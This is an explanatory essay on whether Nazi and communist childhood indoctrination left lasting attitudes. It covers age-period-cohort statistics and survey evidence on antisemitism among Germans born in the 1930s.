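# How long childhood indoctrination by political regimes lasts

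## What does it mean to say that a regime's indoctrination lasted?

Germans born in the 1930s were still the country's most antisemitic generation in the national social surveys of 1996 and 2006. They were about six to 15 years old when the Nazi regime fell. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, attribute their greater antisemitism to what the regime had taught them as children, more than half a century earlier.

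Several twentieth-century regimes set out to form the values of the young. Nazi Germany did so from 1933 to 1945, and communist governments did so for about seventy years in the Soviet Union and about forty in Eastern Europe, including East Germany. They ran the schools, the youth organisations and the press, and wanted every child to grow up believing their doctrine. After these regimes fell, social scientists could put the same questions to people who had grown up under them and people who had not. The conclusions they can draw from the answers depend on what counts as indoctrination and what it means for it to have lasted.

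### Indoctrination, socialisation and habit

In the late nineteenth century, "indoctrination" was another word for education. It took on a negative meaning, close to propaganda and brainwashing, after the First World War, according to Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues (2024) in *Varieties of Indoctrination*. Philosophers have since tried to distinguish it from teaching. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, groups their theories by whether they focus on the content, method or outcome of the teaching.

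Under a content theory, indoctrination is the teaching of an ideology, but then a teacher who explains why democracy is just would also be indoctrinating. Under a method theory, it is teaching that gets pupils to believe something without enabling them to weigh it rationally, but many indoctrinators do drill their pupils in arguments and in rebuttals to the other side. Under an outcome theory, it is teaching that produces dogmatism, the habit of dismissing relevant challenges to one's beliefs. An outcome theory is a poor starting point for studying how long indoctrination lasts, because lessons that left no dogmatism behind would not count as indoctrination, and so the definition would settle part of the answer in advance.

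Neundorf and colleagues avoid the problem by defining indoctrination as a deliberate, regime-led effort to produce citizens who support the regime's values and principles, comply voluntarily, and stay loyal in a crisis. Whether the effort works is a separate, empirical question. The definition covers democracies as well as dictatorships, which some readers will find too broad, but the line between indoctrination and ordinary schooling is hard to draw in practice. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the example of an American primary school classroom with a flag and "In God We Trust" on the wall, which one parent would see as decoration and another as partisan teaching. Nazi and communist schooling, by contrast, was clearly indoctrination.

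Indoctrination is the part of socialisation that a regime plans. Socialisation covers all the ways people pick up values, from parents, friends, churches and events, and most of it is unplanned.

People also grow used to a way of life, and this is harder to separate from indoctrination. *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2014) reports that in 1989 private business produced only about 5% of output in Czechoslovakia, Albania and most Soviet republics, and about 15% in most of Yugoslavia. Someone whose job, pension and medical care had always come from the state might well expect the state to provide them, even if no teacher had persuaded her that it should. She would give the same survey answer as a convinced socialist.

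### What the regimes taught

Neundorf and colleagues list what a regime needs to indoctrinate through schools: a coherent doctrine, central control of the school system, control over teachers, and time in the curriculum for political education. The Nazi regime had all of these within a few years. A directive of January 1934 obliged schools to educate pupils "in the spirit of National Socialism", and the regime replaced the old textbooks with its own, according to *Schools in Nazi Germany* on the teaching website Spartacus Educational. By 1937 about 97% of teachers belonged to the Nazi teachers' league, but many had joined under pressure, according to *How the Third Reich transformed German schools into centres of Nazi indoctrination* on another teaching website, History Skills. The membership figure is therefore better evidence of control than of conviction.

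Nazi schools taught racial doctrine throughout the curriculum, not only in biology. *Taught to hate*, Voigtländer and Voth's (2015) summary of their study for general readers, quotes an arithmetic exercise that called Jews aliens, gave the German population as 66,060,000 and the number of Jews as 499,682, and asked for the percentage of aliens (about 0.75). It also reproduces a photograph of a lesson in which two Jewish pupils stand before the class with lowered eyes while the teacher points to a written warning against Jews. Other material was milder. A 1940 reading primer from Bremen, translated in the German Propaganda Archive's *Excerpts from a Nazi Reading Primer*, includes a story that is more about toughness and belonging than race. A boy called Otto marches with the Hitler Youth in new boots, grits his teeth when his feet hurt, and gets help from two comrades with some ointment.

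The Hitler Youth continued the indoctrination after school. Its membership reached 65% of Germans aged 10 to 18 in 1937 and 82% in 1940, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Membership became compulsory in 1939, and the museum notes that the authorities banned or dissolved competing youth groups. Jews could not join. Voigtländer and Voth count 45 pages on racial ideology among the 105 pages of the official handbook for schooling the Hitler Youth, published in 1937. Calvin University's translation of the racial sections explains that the handbook was background reading for leaders, who were to pass its contents on to the boys. The page count therefore shows what the regime wanted taught, but not how much of it reached the boys or how much they believed.

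Children's exposure to indoctrination also depended on their age. A child born in 1936 was at most nine when the regime fell, and so had some years of Nazi schooling but was never old enough for the Hitler Youth. Any effect on people born in the second half of the 1930s must therefore have come mostly from school, home and what they heard around them.

Communist states used similar institutions to teach a different doctrine. East German schools taught a compulsory civics course, *Staatsbürgerkunde*, based on Marxism-Leninism, and from 1978 they added military instruction in the ninth and tenth grades. Children joined the Pioneers when they started school and moved on to the Free German Youth at 14. Membership was legally voluntary, but pupils who refused could be denied a place at an academic secondary school or university. At about 14, most also took part in the *Jugendweihe*, a secular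 coming-of-age ceremony where they made a pledge to the socialist state. The Soviet Union had set the pattern for these youth groups with its Little Octobrists, Young Pioneers and Komsomol, and other countries in the bloc had their own versions. The Komsomol kept its members into their late twenties.

The core of communist doctrine was political and economic: the leading role of the party, state ownership, and the superiority of socialism over capitalism. It had no counterpart to the Nazi fixation on a racial enemy. Pop-Eleches and Tucker distinguish the Stalinist years, when propaganda was heavy and dissent was risky, from later periods, when few true believers remained and party members had joined mainly for their careers. They suspect that by then many people treated the regime's indoctrination as a sort of joke. The usual measure of exposure, the number of years a person lived under the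 regime from age six, does not capture this difference because it counts a year of school in 1951 the same as one in 1985.

### Indoctrination effects, resistance effects and no effect

Exposure to a regime could have caused a lasting shift towards its beliefs, which is an indoctrination effect, or a lasting shift away from them, which is a resistance effect. Pop-Eleches and Tucker, who use the term resistance, reason that life under communism could be so brutal and repressive that more of it would make people more favourable to democracy and markets. Exposure could also have made no lasting difference.

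A study may find no average effect even if a regime changed many people for life, because it may have converted some citizens and repelled about as many others. A small average effect could likewise result from larger effects that partly cancel out. A regime may also have achieved its aims even if its indoctrination had no lasting effect. Neundorf and colleagues point out that citizens also learn which beliefs and behaviours to display in public. If people who are privately indifferent to a government's doctrine still behave as it wants for forty years, the government has gained a good deal, but a survey taken after its fall would show little of that.

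### When attitudes form

Whether early teaching can last depends partly on how attitudes develop over a lifetime. The best-known account, the impressionable years hypothesis, holds that political attitudes form mostly between about 17 or 18 and 25 and change little afterwards. Krosnick and Alwin tested this in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989; abstract reprinted in Understanding Society's *How are an individual's political values formed?*, 2026). They used American election studies that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1956 and 1980, and estimated how stable attitudes were at each age after allowing for unreliable answers. Openness to change fell steeply after early adulthood and stayed low. The data did not support the rival idea that people grow gradually more rigid throughout life. People aged 66 to 83 did give less consistent answers, but Krosnick and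 Alwin attributed this to random error in how they reported their attitudes.

The hypothesis also holds that even at the most vulnerable age people do not change without substantial pressure, as the psychologist David Sears wrote in a 1983 passage that Understanding Society also quotes. Later work by Sears and Nicholas Valentino fits this. Adolescents' party loyalties became firmer during an American presidential campaign, but their attitudes on matters less central to the campaign did not, and there was no further change in the quiet year that followed.

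In a separate view that Sears called persistence, what people absorb before adulthood is relatively immune to later change. Germans born in the 1930s turned 18 between 1948 and 1957, after the Nazi regime had gone, so on a simple reading of the impressionable years hypothesis, the postwar years should have influenced them most. A lasting Nazi effect in this generation fits the persistence view better. It could still fit the impressionable years hypothesis if postwar society put little pressure on young people to give up what they had learned about Jews.

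A third view, opposed to the other two, is that people revise their attitudes throughout life as circumstances change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested this on 183 questions that an American survey had asked the same adults three times, about two years apart. If people update their views, a change between the first and second interviews should last until the third. If they have settled dispositions, a changed answer is a temporary departure from a fixed baseline. Across 536 sets of data, the settled model fitted better in 71% and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better every time for only three questions, which asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home.

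Four years is a short period, however, and longer studies find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used 428 measures from six long-running panel studies in five countries and found strong support for lasting change over people's lives, though the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 survey items, similarly finds that change within a person is common and usually small.

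On this evidence, a childhood attitude could plausibly survive for decades, but it need not. The gap a regime leaves between two groups may be modest, and small changes could close it if most of them ran in one direction for fifty years. Vaisey and Kiley also allow that major public events can permanently shift settled attitudes, and few public events are larger than the collapse of a regime.

### Three senses of "lasting"

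In the most direct sense, a regime's indoctrination lasted if individuals go on believing what it taught them as children, as when a woman who was taught at nine that Jews were a danger to Germany still believes it at seventy. To observe this properly, researchers would need to interview the same people over many years, starting under the regime, but dictatorships seldom allow honest surveys. Most studies instead compare people of different ages or from different places long afterwards and infer what happened in between.

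"Lasting" can also describe a gap in views between populations, such as East and West Germans. The gap may narrow without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with other views replace them. It may also persist for reasons that have little to do with indoctrination. If factories close after a regime falls and unemployment stays high, people may keep wanting more help from the state, whatever they learned at school.

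The attitude may also pass to people who never lived under the regime, through parents, neighbours or teachers. In this sense, indoctrination could outlast everyone who received it. Indoctrination can last in one of the three senses but not in another. For example, people can hold a belief until they die without passing it on, or the belief can weaken in each person and still leave a trace in the next generation. A claim that indoctrination lasted or wore off is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people it is about.

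### What survey answers can hide

Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, define an attitude as a latent predisposition to respond favourably or unfavourably to something, which researchers have to infer from people's answers. The German survey asked seven questions about Jews, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth averaged all seven to get a broad measure with less of the noise in single answers. They also counted as committed antisemites those who scored 6 or 7 on each of three hostile statements: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that they share the blame for their own persecution, and that they exploit their status as victims. About 4% of respondents met that standard.

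The wording of a question greatly affects how many people give hostile answers. One in five respondents gave the most hostile answer on whether Jews exploit their victim status, but fewer than one in twenty-five did so on having a Jewish neighbour. About half chose the middle of the scale on the neighbour question and on the one about a Jew marrying into the family. Some of them presumably did not mind either way. Others may have minded but preferred not to tell an interviewer, since open antisemitism carries a heavy stigma in Germany.

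If all generations conceal socially unacceptable views to the same degree, a survey understates how common those views are but still ranks the generations correctly. The comparison is misleading if some generations conceal more than others. Germans who went to school well after 1945 may have learned more thoroughly not to express antisemitic views, in which case part of the gap between them and older Germans would reflect a difference in candour. The problem is smaller for communism, because people can usually admit to wanting generous state pensions without embarrassment, although admitting to a dislike of democracy is more awkward.

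Researchers who train AI models face a similar question. They instil values in a model at one stage and then train it further, so they need to know whether the early values survive and whether the model's answers reliably reflect its values.

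## How can a regime's effect be told apart from age and the times?

Older people in Germany and in formerly communist countries often answer political questions differently from younger people, and the years they spent under a dictatorship are only one possible reason. A German woman who was 60 in 1996 had started school under Hitler, but she was also approaching retirement. She differed from a woman of 30 in the same survey in both age and upbringing.

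Social scientists distinguish age, period and cohort effects. Age effects come from growing older, period effects from events that touch everyone around the time of a survey, and cohort effects from when people were born. Indoctrination is one source of cohort effects, but a war or an expansion of schooling can also produce them. In their methods review *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Fosse and Winship (2019) stress that each label stands in for several causes. In their example of political alienation, age may stand for marriage and children, period for the unemployment rate and who is president, and cohort for education and the size of the generation.

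### The arithmetic of the problem

A person's age in a survey is the survey year minus their birth year, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Someone born in 1940 who answers in 1990 is 50, or 49 if they haven't yet had their birthday that year.

Suppose that a person's attitude score changes by α points for every year of age, by π points for every calendar year, and by γ points for every year later that the person was born. With a for age, p for the survey year and c for the birth year, the expected score is, apart from a constant,

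attitude = αa + πp + γc

Now add any number k to α and to γ, and subtract k from π. The expected score becomes

(α + k)a + (π − k)p + (γ + k)c = αa + πp + γc + k(a − p + c)

Because p = a + c, the last bracket is always zero, so changing k doesn't change the prediction for any person in any survey. Infinitely many combinations of the three trends therefore fit the answers equally well.

In the LIFE Newsletter (2025), the psychologist Julia Rohrer simulated data in which the outcome rises by 0.4 points per year of age, falls by 0.3 per calendar year and rises by 0.5 for each later birth year. The table below compares her numbers with two alternatives that use other values of k.

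| Version | Per year of age (α) | Per calendar year (π) | Per later birth year (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrer's numbers | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| No age effect (k = −0.4) | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| No cohort effect (k = −0.5) | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the score measures support for markets, and a 1990 survey includes a 60-year-old born in 1930 and a 30-year-old born in 1960. In Rohrer's version, the older person gains 12 points from being 30 years older and loses 15 from being born 30 years earlier, so she scores 3 points lower. The other two versions also predict that she scores 3 points lower. If both people answer the survey again in 2000, all three versions predict that each will have gained one point.

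But the versions have opposite implications for indoctrination. If age has no effect, the whole 3-point gap comes from the two people's birth years, as it would if communism had taught the older one to distrust markets. If birth year has no effect, the whole gap comes from ageing, and the 30-year-old will be as sceptical at 60 as the older person is now, after adjusting for the changing times.

Rohrer points out that researchers could observe everyone in the population over their whole lives and still not know which version was right. The answers do determine certain combinations of the trends. People followed over time change by α + π per year, here +0.1. In a single survey, people a year older differ by α − γ, here −0.1. People who reach the same age a year later differ by π + γ, here +0.2. A researcher who knew any one of the three trends could work out the other two.

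### A hump is easier to detect than a slope

The problem affects only straight-line trends. If one generation departs from the line its neighbours form, the departure remains whatever the value of k.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 in every thousand Germans born in the 1920s are committed antisemites, 60 of those born in the 1930s and 30 of those born in the 1940s. The average of the two outer decades is 35, so the 1930s figure is 25 above it. Adding a linear trend of k per decade, centred on the 1930s, changes the figures to 40 − k, 60 and 30 + k. The outer average is still 35, and the 1930s figure is still 25 above it. Nielsen (2025), in *Two-sample Age-period-cohort Models*, uses this kind of comparison, called a double difference, as the basic quantity in the analysis, and advises researchers to tie their questions to such non-linear parts and to the combined trends.

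One survey can't show whether a hump belongs to a generation or to an age group. People born in the 1930s were about 57 to 66 in 1996, so a hump at those ages in that year's survey could be due to their age. Ten years later they were about 67 to 76. The hump belongs to their birth years if it moved with them, and to their age if it stayed at 57 to 66.

This reasoning also assumes that age, period and cohort effects do not interact. A scandal that angered only people near retirement would violate that assumption, because the effect of the year would depend on age. Rohrer concedes that the assumption may be unrealistic, but notes that allowing for interactions makes the problem considerably worse.

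If a yearly survey records age in five-year bands, even some departures from trend become uncertain, because a pattern that repeats every five years can move between the period and cohort effects without changing the model's predictions. According to *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026), statisticians have written about this problem since at least 1979, and Holford warned in 2006 that researchers could mistake the repeating pattern for a real cycle. The grouping cannot create a single hump ten years wide, because that is not a repeating pattern, but it can distort the hump's year-by-year shape. Recording exact ages avoids the problem.

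A hump also shows only how a generation differs from those born just before and after it. If Germans born in the 1920s and 1940s had absorbed some of the same teaching, the hump would understate the regime's effect on those born in between.

### Why years under communism track age so closely

Most research on communism looks for a slope, not a hump. Pop-Eleches and Tucker say that starting the count of exposure a few years before or after age six would change their results little. For a regime that lasted from year S to year E, a person born in year c had

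years of exposure = E − max(S, c + 6)

where "max" picks the later of the two dates. Anyone who turned six after E had no exposure.

In a country that was communist from 1945 to 1990, someone born in 1950 had 34 years of exposure to the regime, counting from age six. Someone born in 1960 had 24, and someone born in 1970 had 14. In a survey taken in 1990, exposure equals age minus six for everyone aged 6 to 51. In a survey taken in 1998, it equals age minus 14 for everyone aged 14 to 59. Among these people, a researcher cannot separate the effect of an extra year of communism from that of an extra year of age.

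Fosse and Winship warn that replacing birth year with another variable does not solve the problem when that variable is a straight-line function of birth year, as years of exposure are here. Exposure is a cause and birth year is only a date, but exposure is still tied to age and survey year by an exact linear relationship, just as birth year was.

### Ways out, and what each one assumes

Under the formula, exposure stops rising with age among people who turned six before communism arrived. Pop-Eleches and Tucker give the example of a 55-year-old and a 75-year-old in 1990, who would both have lived through 45 years of it. Suppose a year of exposure has effect β, a year of age has effect α, and there are no other cohort effects. Among people under 51 in 1990, someone a year older has had one more year of both, so their attitudes differ by α + β. Among people over 51, a year of age adds no exposure,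 so attitudes differ by α alone. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives β.

The calculation is valid only if a year of age has the same effect before and after 51. This is a strong assumption because retirement and widowhood come after 51, and because the older group lived through the war and went to school, at least for a time, under a different regime. The calculation also ignores how old people were during those 45 years. The 75-year-old was 30 in 1945 and spent all 45 years as an adult, while the 55-year-old was ten and spent about eight of them as a child. If childhood years have more effect, the two did not have equivalent exposure.

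Exposure to communism also varies between countries. Pop-Eleches and Tucker date communism in the Soviet Union from 1918, but in the Baltic republics and western Ukraine from 1945. By their rule, a Russian aged 75 in 1990 had 69 years of exposure, and an Estonian of the same age had 45. Because the two were born in the same year and surveyed in the same year, age and period cannot explain a difference between them, but the many other differences between Russians and Estonians can. Pop-Eleches and Tucker therefore also estimate their models with fixed effects for each country and survey year. This removes whatever all Russians or all Estonians have in common, and leaves only comparisons between people of different ages in the same country.

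The remaining assumption is that, without older Russians' extra years of communism, older and younger Russians would have differed as much as older and younger Estonians did. It concerns mainly the old, because a Russian and an Estonian both born in 1950 had the same exposure up to 1990. Older Russians had also lived through collectivisation and the terror of the 1930s as Soviet citizens, and older Estonians had not. Nielsen's analysis of two samples shows that the straight-line parts of age, period and cohort effects remain untestable when researchers compare two countries or groups. A researcher can separate the differences between the countries' trends by assuming, for example, that the calendar years had the same effect in both, but the answers cannot confirm this.

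Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, hold birth year constant but cannot by themselves separate the effects of ageing from those of the times, because people grow a year older with each calendar year. The change that a panel records is the sum of the two, α + π, and Fosse and Winship list the belief that panels are immune to this problem among researchers' mistakes. A panel is more useful if it includes both people who lived under the regime and people who did not. If ageing and events influence both groups alike, any difference in how they change must have another cause. Researchers usually compare East and West Germans, which assumes that the two groups would have resembled each other had the country not been divided. Even then, events may not have influenced them alike, since reunification changed daily life in the East far more than in the West. Panels are therefore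 better at showing whether a gap narrowed than at explaining how it arose.

Reforms with sharp start dates allow much narrower comparisons. If a new curriculum applies only to children who start school after a certain date, those who just missed it and those who just received it are almost the same age, and researchers can interview them in the same year. A sudden jump in attitudes between the two groups departs from the trend, so researchers can detect it even though age and survey year together determine birth year. They can attribute the jump to the curriculum only if nothing else changed for the same children at the same time. A comparison region makes that assumption more credible. When West German states moved the start of the school year to the autumn, some pupils had a shortened school year, but pupils in Bavaria, where school had always started in the autumn, did not. A researcher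 can check whether the same birth years stand out in both places.

A jump at a reform date measures only the effect of that reform on children near the date. It does not measure the effect of growing up under the regime as a whole, because the children on both sides of the date lived under it.

### Testing the exposure measure on more surveys

Pop-Eleches and Tucker had at most two surveys per country and wanted to know whether so few could produce reliable estimates of exposure. To test this, they used a larger dataset that Anja Neundorf had assembled for a 2010 study. It contained 102 surveys of 75,192 respondents in ten East European countries between 1990 and 2003, with nine to eleven surveys per country. The dataset had no questions on support for democracy as a principle, so they used a question on whether people were satisfied with how democracy worked in their country. Their test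 therefore concerns the method and cannot confirm their main findings.

Using all 102 surveys, they estimated an exposure coefficient of −0.034 in a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no answer. This means that each additional year under communism lowered the odds of being satisfied by about 3%. They then repeated the estimate with most of the surveys removed. The coefficient was −0.028 with one or two surveys per country, as in their own data, −0.032 with only the surveys of 1992 and 2002, and −0.030 with only those of 1992 and 1997. The standard error was 0.003 for the full set and 0.005 or 0.006 for the subsets, so none of the differences is large enough to matter.

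This is good evidence that two surveys per country give much the same answer as ten. But all four estimates rest on the same assumptions about age, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. If the method wrongly attributes some of the effect of ageing to communism, the error will remain even with 102 surveys.

A second part of the test gives some reason for concern. Pop-Eleches and Tucker repeated the analysis with Neundorf's own measure, which records only whether a person was born between 1930 and 1975, the "Cold War cohort". When the model controlled for years of exposure, the age coefficient on the full data was +0.017, meaning that older people were more satisfied with democracy. With the yes-or-no measure it was −0.008. They comment that the age effect was about half as large, but its sign also changed.

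The two models' results are more similar than this suggests. Among people who turned six under communism, each extra year of age comes with an extra year of exposure, so the exposure model implies a combined change of 0.017 − 0.034 = −0.017 per year of age. In both models, older people who grew up under communism were less satisfied than younger ones. The exposure model attributes this decline to years under the regime, partly offset by an opposite effect of age, while the other model attributes it to age and treats communism as a fixed drop for everyone in the cohort. Both models classified 67.0% of the answers correctly on the full data, so their fit does not show which explanation is right.

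When Pop-Eleches and Tucker put exposure and cohort into one model, both effects remained statistically significant, but the exposure effect shrank by about 35% and the cohort effect by about 50%. They conclude that the two might complement each other. The size of any effect per year of communism evidently depends a good deal on how a researcher describes exposure.

### What statisticians now recommend

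Fosse and Winship are sceptical of nearly all the standard solutions. The most common is to leave out one of the three variables, which assumes that it has no effect. Others assume that two neighbouring groups do not differ, such as people aged 20 to 24 and those aged 25 to 29. That assumption determines the whole age trend, so even a small error in it grows across the age range.

The assumption is harder to see in more elaborate models. The hierarchical age-period-cohort model, a popular multilevel model, tends to set the cohort trend near zero because of how it divides unexplained variation. Fosse and Winship applied it to data on Americans' party loyalties, trust in other people and vocabulary, and found a flat cohort trend each time. The model would be an especially poor choice for research on indoctrination, since its estimates would mostly miss any effect that grew steadily with years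 under the regime.

Using exposure in place of birth year is more defensible because it at least makes the assumption visible, namely that birth year influences attitudes only through exposure and the other variables in the model, such as education. This can be partly tested, since no unexplained humps should remain across birth years once exposure is in the model. *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach to the identification of age-period-cohort models* (2017), by Bijlsma, Daniel, Janssen and colleagues, examined the broader strategy of replacing dates with measured causes, using simulated data on deaths from heart disease. It found that the strategy can go wrong when the list of causes is incomplete, or when a cause depends on more than one of age, calendar year and birth year. Research on regimes runs both risks. A model may leave out childhood experience of war, which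 also depends on birth year, and the prosperity a person has known depends on both age and calendar year.

Fosse and Winship prefer to report a range instead of a single estimate. In Rohrer's example, if a researcher assumes that support for markets does not fall with age, the age effect α is at least zero. Because α − γ is −0.1, the cohort effect γ must be at least 0.1, and because α + π is 0.1, the period effect π can be at most 0.1. Under that assumption, later-born people are more favourable to markets because of when they were born, but the exact size of the effect is unknown.

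Departures from a straight-line trend can narrow the range further. Suppose the age pattern, with its straight-line part removed, falls by as much as 2 points between two neighbouring age groups. If we assume that the full effect of age never declines, the straight-line part must rise by at least 2 points per age group to offset that fall.

Recent work applies these ideas to other subjects. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that being cut off from digital technology becomes more common with age and less common over time and in later generations, then calculates the largest and smallest trends consistent with those assumptions. *Beyond age and generations* (2025) assumes a direction in which personality traits change with age, and its results suggest that several differences previously attributed to generations may reflect the period instead. Rohrer's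 *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* applies the method to attitudes to working mothers in the German General Social Survey, which also asked about Jews in 1996 and 2006.

The method requires a credible assumption. Most people would accept that the old use computers less than the young, but it is much less clear how ageing affects someone's view of democracy. Pop-Eleches and Tucker see no obvious reason why being older should make a person more or less favourable to democracy or markets. However, their estimated age coefficient changed sign when they measured exposure differently, which makes it hard to accept an age trend of zero, an assumption that would determine the other two trends.

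A regime's effect is easier to separate from age and the times when the regime was short. The Nazi regime lasted 12 years, so the number of years Germans spent under it between the ages of 6 and 17 rises from zero for those born in 1915 to 12 for those born in 1927, then falls back to zero for those born in 1939. A linear trend across birth years cannot produce this rise and fall. In a country that was communist from 1945 to 1990, by contrast, everyone born between 1939 and 1972 spent all 12 of those years under the regime, and only their adult years under it differ.

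If every childhood year under the Nazis had counted equally, the effect would be largest among Germans born in the late 1920s, who had the most such years. But the generation that stands out in the surveys was born in the 1930s. Younger children may have absorbed more per year, or something else may have set this generation apart.

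## Did growing up under the Nazis leave lasting antisemitism?

The main evidence of a lasting effect comes from the 1996 and 2006 rounds of the German General Social Survey (ALLBUS), which interviews a representative sample of residents every two years. About 6,800 people took part. Voigtländer and Voth kept the roughly 5,300 whose parents and grandparents were German. They lived in 264 towns and cities.

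The table gives the share of hostile answers to each of the seven questions about Jews. A hostile answer is a 5, 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale, after reversing the scale for questions where agreement is friendly.

| Question | Hostile answers (5 to 7) | Most hostile answer (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Jews have too much influence in the world | 27.2% | 9.2% |
| Jews share the blame for their own persecution | 17.0% | 5.5% |
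| Jews exploit their victim status | 45.7% | 20.3% |
| Jews should have equal rights | 21.5% | 7.3% |
| I am ashamed of German crimes against Jews | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| A Jew marrying into the family | 25.7% | 10.2% |
| Having a Jewish neighbour | 11.8% | 3.7% |

The narrow measure, committed antisemitism, consists of the first three statements, which ALLBUS uses only for Jews. Its questions about equal rights, marriage and neighbours also cover other minorities. The broad measure is the average of all seven answers, and a quarter of respondents scored 4 or more on it.

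A weakness of the broad measure is that one-seventh of the score comes from the question on shame, which has little to do with the other six. In *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, an earlier working paper on the same surveys, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) report that its correlations with the other questions are only 0.14 to 0.18, while the questions on marriage and neighbours have a correlation of 0.65.

### The generation born in the 1930s

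About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Among people born after 1950, the share was about 3%.

Voigtländer and Voth then compared people of the same sex and education, with similar views of the economy, in towns of similar size with similar shares of foreigners. They also accounted for the survey year and whether a person lived in the former Soviet zone.

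| Comparison | Committed antisemites | Broad score |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39, against everyone else | +5.8 points | +0.35 |
| Born 1930–39, against others born before 1950 | +3.9 points | +0.20 |
| Born 1920–39, against everyone else | +4.4 points | +0.37 |

In the first row, 3.6% of the comparison group were committed antisemites, and the group's average broad score was 3.15. The article describes people born in the 1930s as approximately twice as likely to hold extreme views, but their rate of 9.4% is about 2.6 times the comparison group's. The margin of error on the 5.8-point difference runs from about 3.5 to 8 points.

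These estimates do not control for age. Antisemitism in the surveys declines fairly steadily from older to younger generations, so comparing people born in the 1930s with everyone else attributes part of that decline to their birth decade. The second row reduces this problem by excluding everyone born in 1950 or later. The gap in committed antisemitism shrinks by a third and the gap in the broad score by more than 40%, though both remain statistically significant. The smaller gaps are the safer estimate of what was peculiar to this generation.

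The broad measure has no obvious hump either, and in the working paper it falls with each successive birth decade. The hump appears in committed antisemitism. It also appears in the broad score once Voigtländer and Voth remove the part predicted by a person's right-wing views and general hostility to foreigners. This suggests that the generation's attitudes toward Jews in particular set it apart, on top of the conservatism of older people.

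Age could still produce a hump, because the article pools the two surveys. Suppose 10% of people aged 57 to 76 were committed antisemites, whenever they were born, and 3% of everyone else. Germans born in the 1930s were in that age range in both surveys, so their pooled share would be 10%. Those born in the 1920s were in it only in 1996 and those born in the 1940s only in 2006, so their pooled shares would be about 6.5% or a little more, creating a hump without any generational effect. But the shares Voigtländer and Voth found on either side of the hump were below 5%, so age alone fits the data poorly.

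The shape of the hump also depends on how births are grouped into decades. In the working paper, the "1930" group covers births from 1925 to 1934, and the neighbouring groups cover 1915 to 1924 and 1935 to 1944. About 7% of each group were committed antisemites, which makes a plateau with a slight peak in the middle. For the two later groups, mixing a generation in which 10% were committed antisemites with one in which 4% or 5% were would give roughly this figure. The figure for the group born from 1915 to 1924 is harder to explain, but its youngest members were over 70 in 1996, so the group was probably small.

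If the 7% in the 1935–44 group is due to people born before 1940, the effect extends to children who had at most four years in Nazi schools. Voigtländer and Voth defend this as plausible. They cite research from several countries showing that preschool children already favour their own group and dislike others. They also cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth and remembered that at five and six he and his friends took in nationalist teaching as naturally as their morning milk. A memoir by a man who became a fervent Nazi is weak evidence about the average child, but it shows that the teaching began early.

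### The missing men of the 1920s

Germans born in the late 1920s spent the most childhood years under the regime, so one would expect them to be the most antisemitic. On the broad measure, both men and women born in the 1920s were more antisemitic than people born in other decades. Women born in the 1920s were also more likely to be committed antisemites, but men were not.

Voigtländer and Voth think the extremists among these men had died. Many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the combat branch of the SS, which suffered very high casualties. Men born in the 1930s were mostly too young to fight, and women born in the 1920s did not serve in combat, so neither group would have lost its most committed members in this way.

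To test the idea, they measured how antisemitic each town had been in the 1920s and 1930s by its pogroms, attacks on synagogues, deportations and residents' letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper. Towns with more of this activity had fewer men born in the 1920s in the later surveys. This fits the explanation, but a pattern among towns is not direct evidence of what the missing men believed. Voth told a reporter, in an article that VINnews carried, "We can't prove it, but it seems likely to us".

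Selective death may account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose that 10% of men born in the 1920s were committed antisemites in 1945 or would have become so, and that 4% of the survivors were. The committed antisemites must then have survived at less than two-fifths the rate of the other men. If one in three of the other men died, about three in four of the committed antisemites must have died. That difference would be extraordinary, even for volunteers in the Waffen-SS, so some survivors probably also changed their minds, perhaps at the front or in captivity. The women's results rule out the possibility that Nazi teaching had no effect on anyone born in the 1920s.

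### Could something else have produced the hump?

Children born in the 1930s also lived through air raids, hunger, the loss of fathers and, for many, flight from the East. Any of these could have left people bitter, and Nazi propaganda blamed the bombing on a Jewish conspiracy led by Britain and America.

In the working paper, Voigtländer and Voth tested whether wartime bombing affected antisemitism. The war destroyed about 40% of the housing stock in German cities, but the damage varied widely between them. Neither the amount of rubble nor the percentage of destroyed flats was significantly related to antisemitism in the surveys, either overall or among people born between 1920 and 1939. However, ALLBUS records where people lived when they answered, not where they grew up, so someone bombed out of Hamburg at eight might have been surveyed in an undamaged town. The result makes bombing an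 unlikely cause of the hump but does not rule it out.

The evidence on flight is indirect. More than ten million Germans fled or were expelled from the eastern territories, and the working paper compares cities that took in many of them with cities that took in few. This comparison is about how far old local attitudes survived, and does not show whether children who fled became more antisemitic than children who stayed. The choice of sample may matter more. In a comparison with immigrants, Voigtländer and Voth count as German only people whose parents and grandparents all came from within today's borders. If their main sample follows the same rule, it leaves out most of the refugees, and flight cannot explain the hump.

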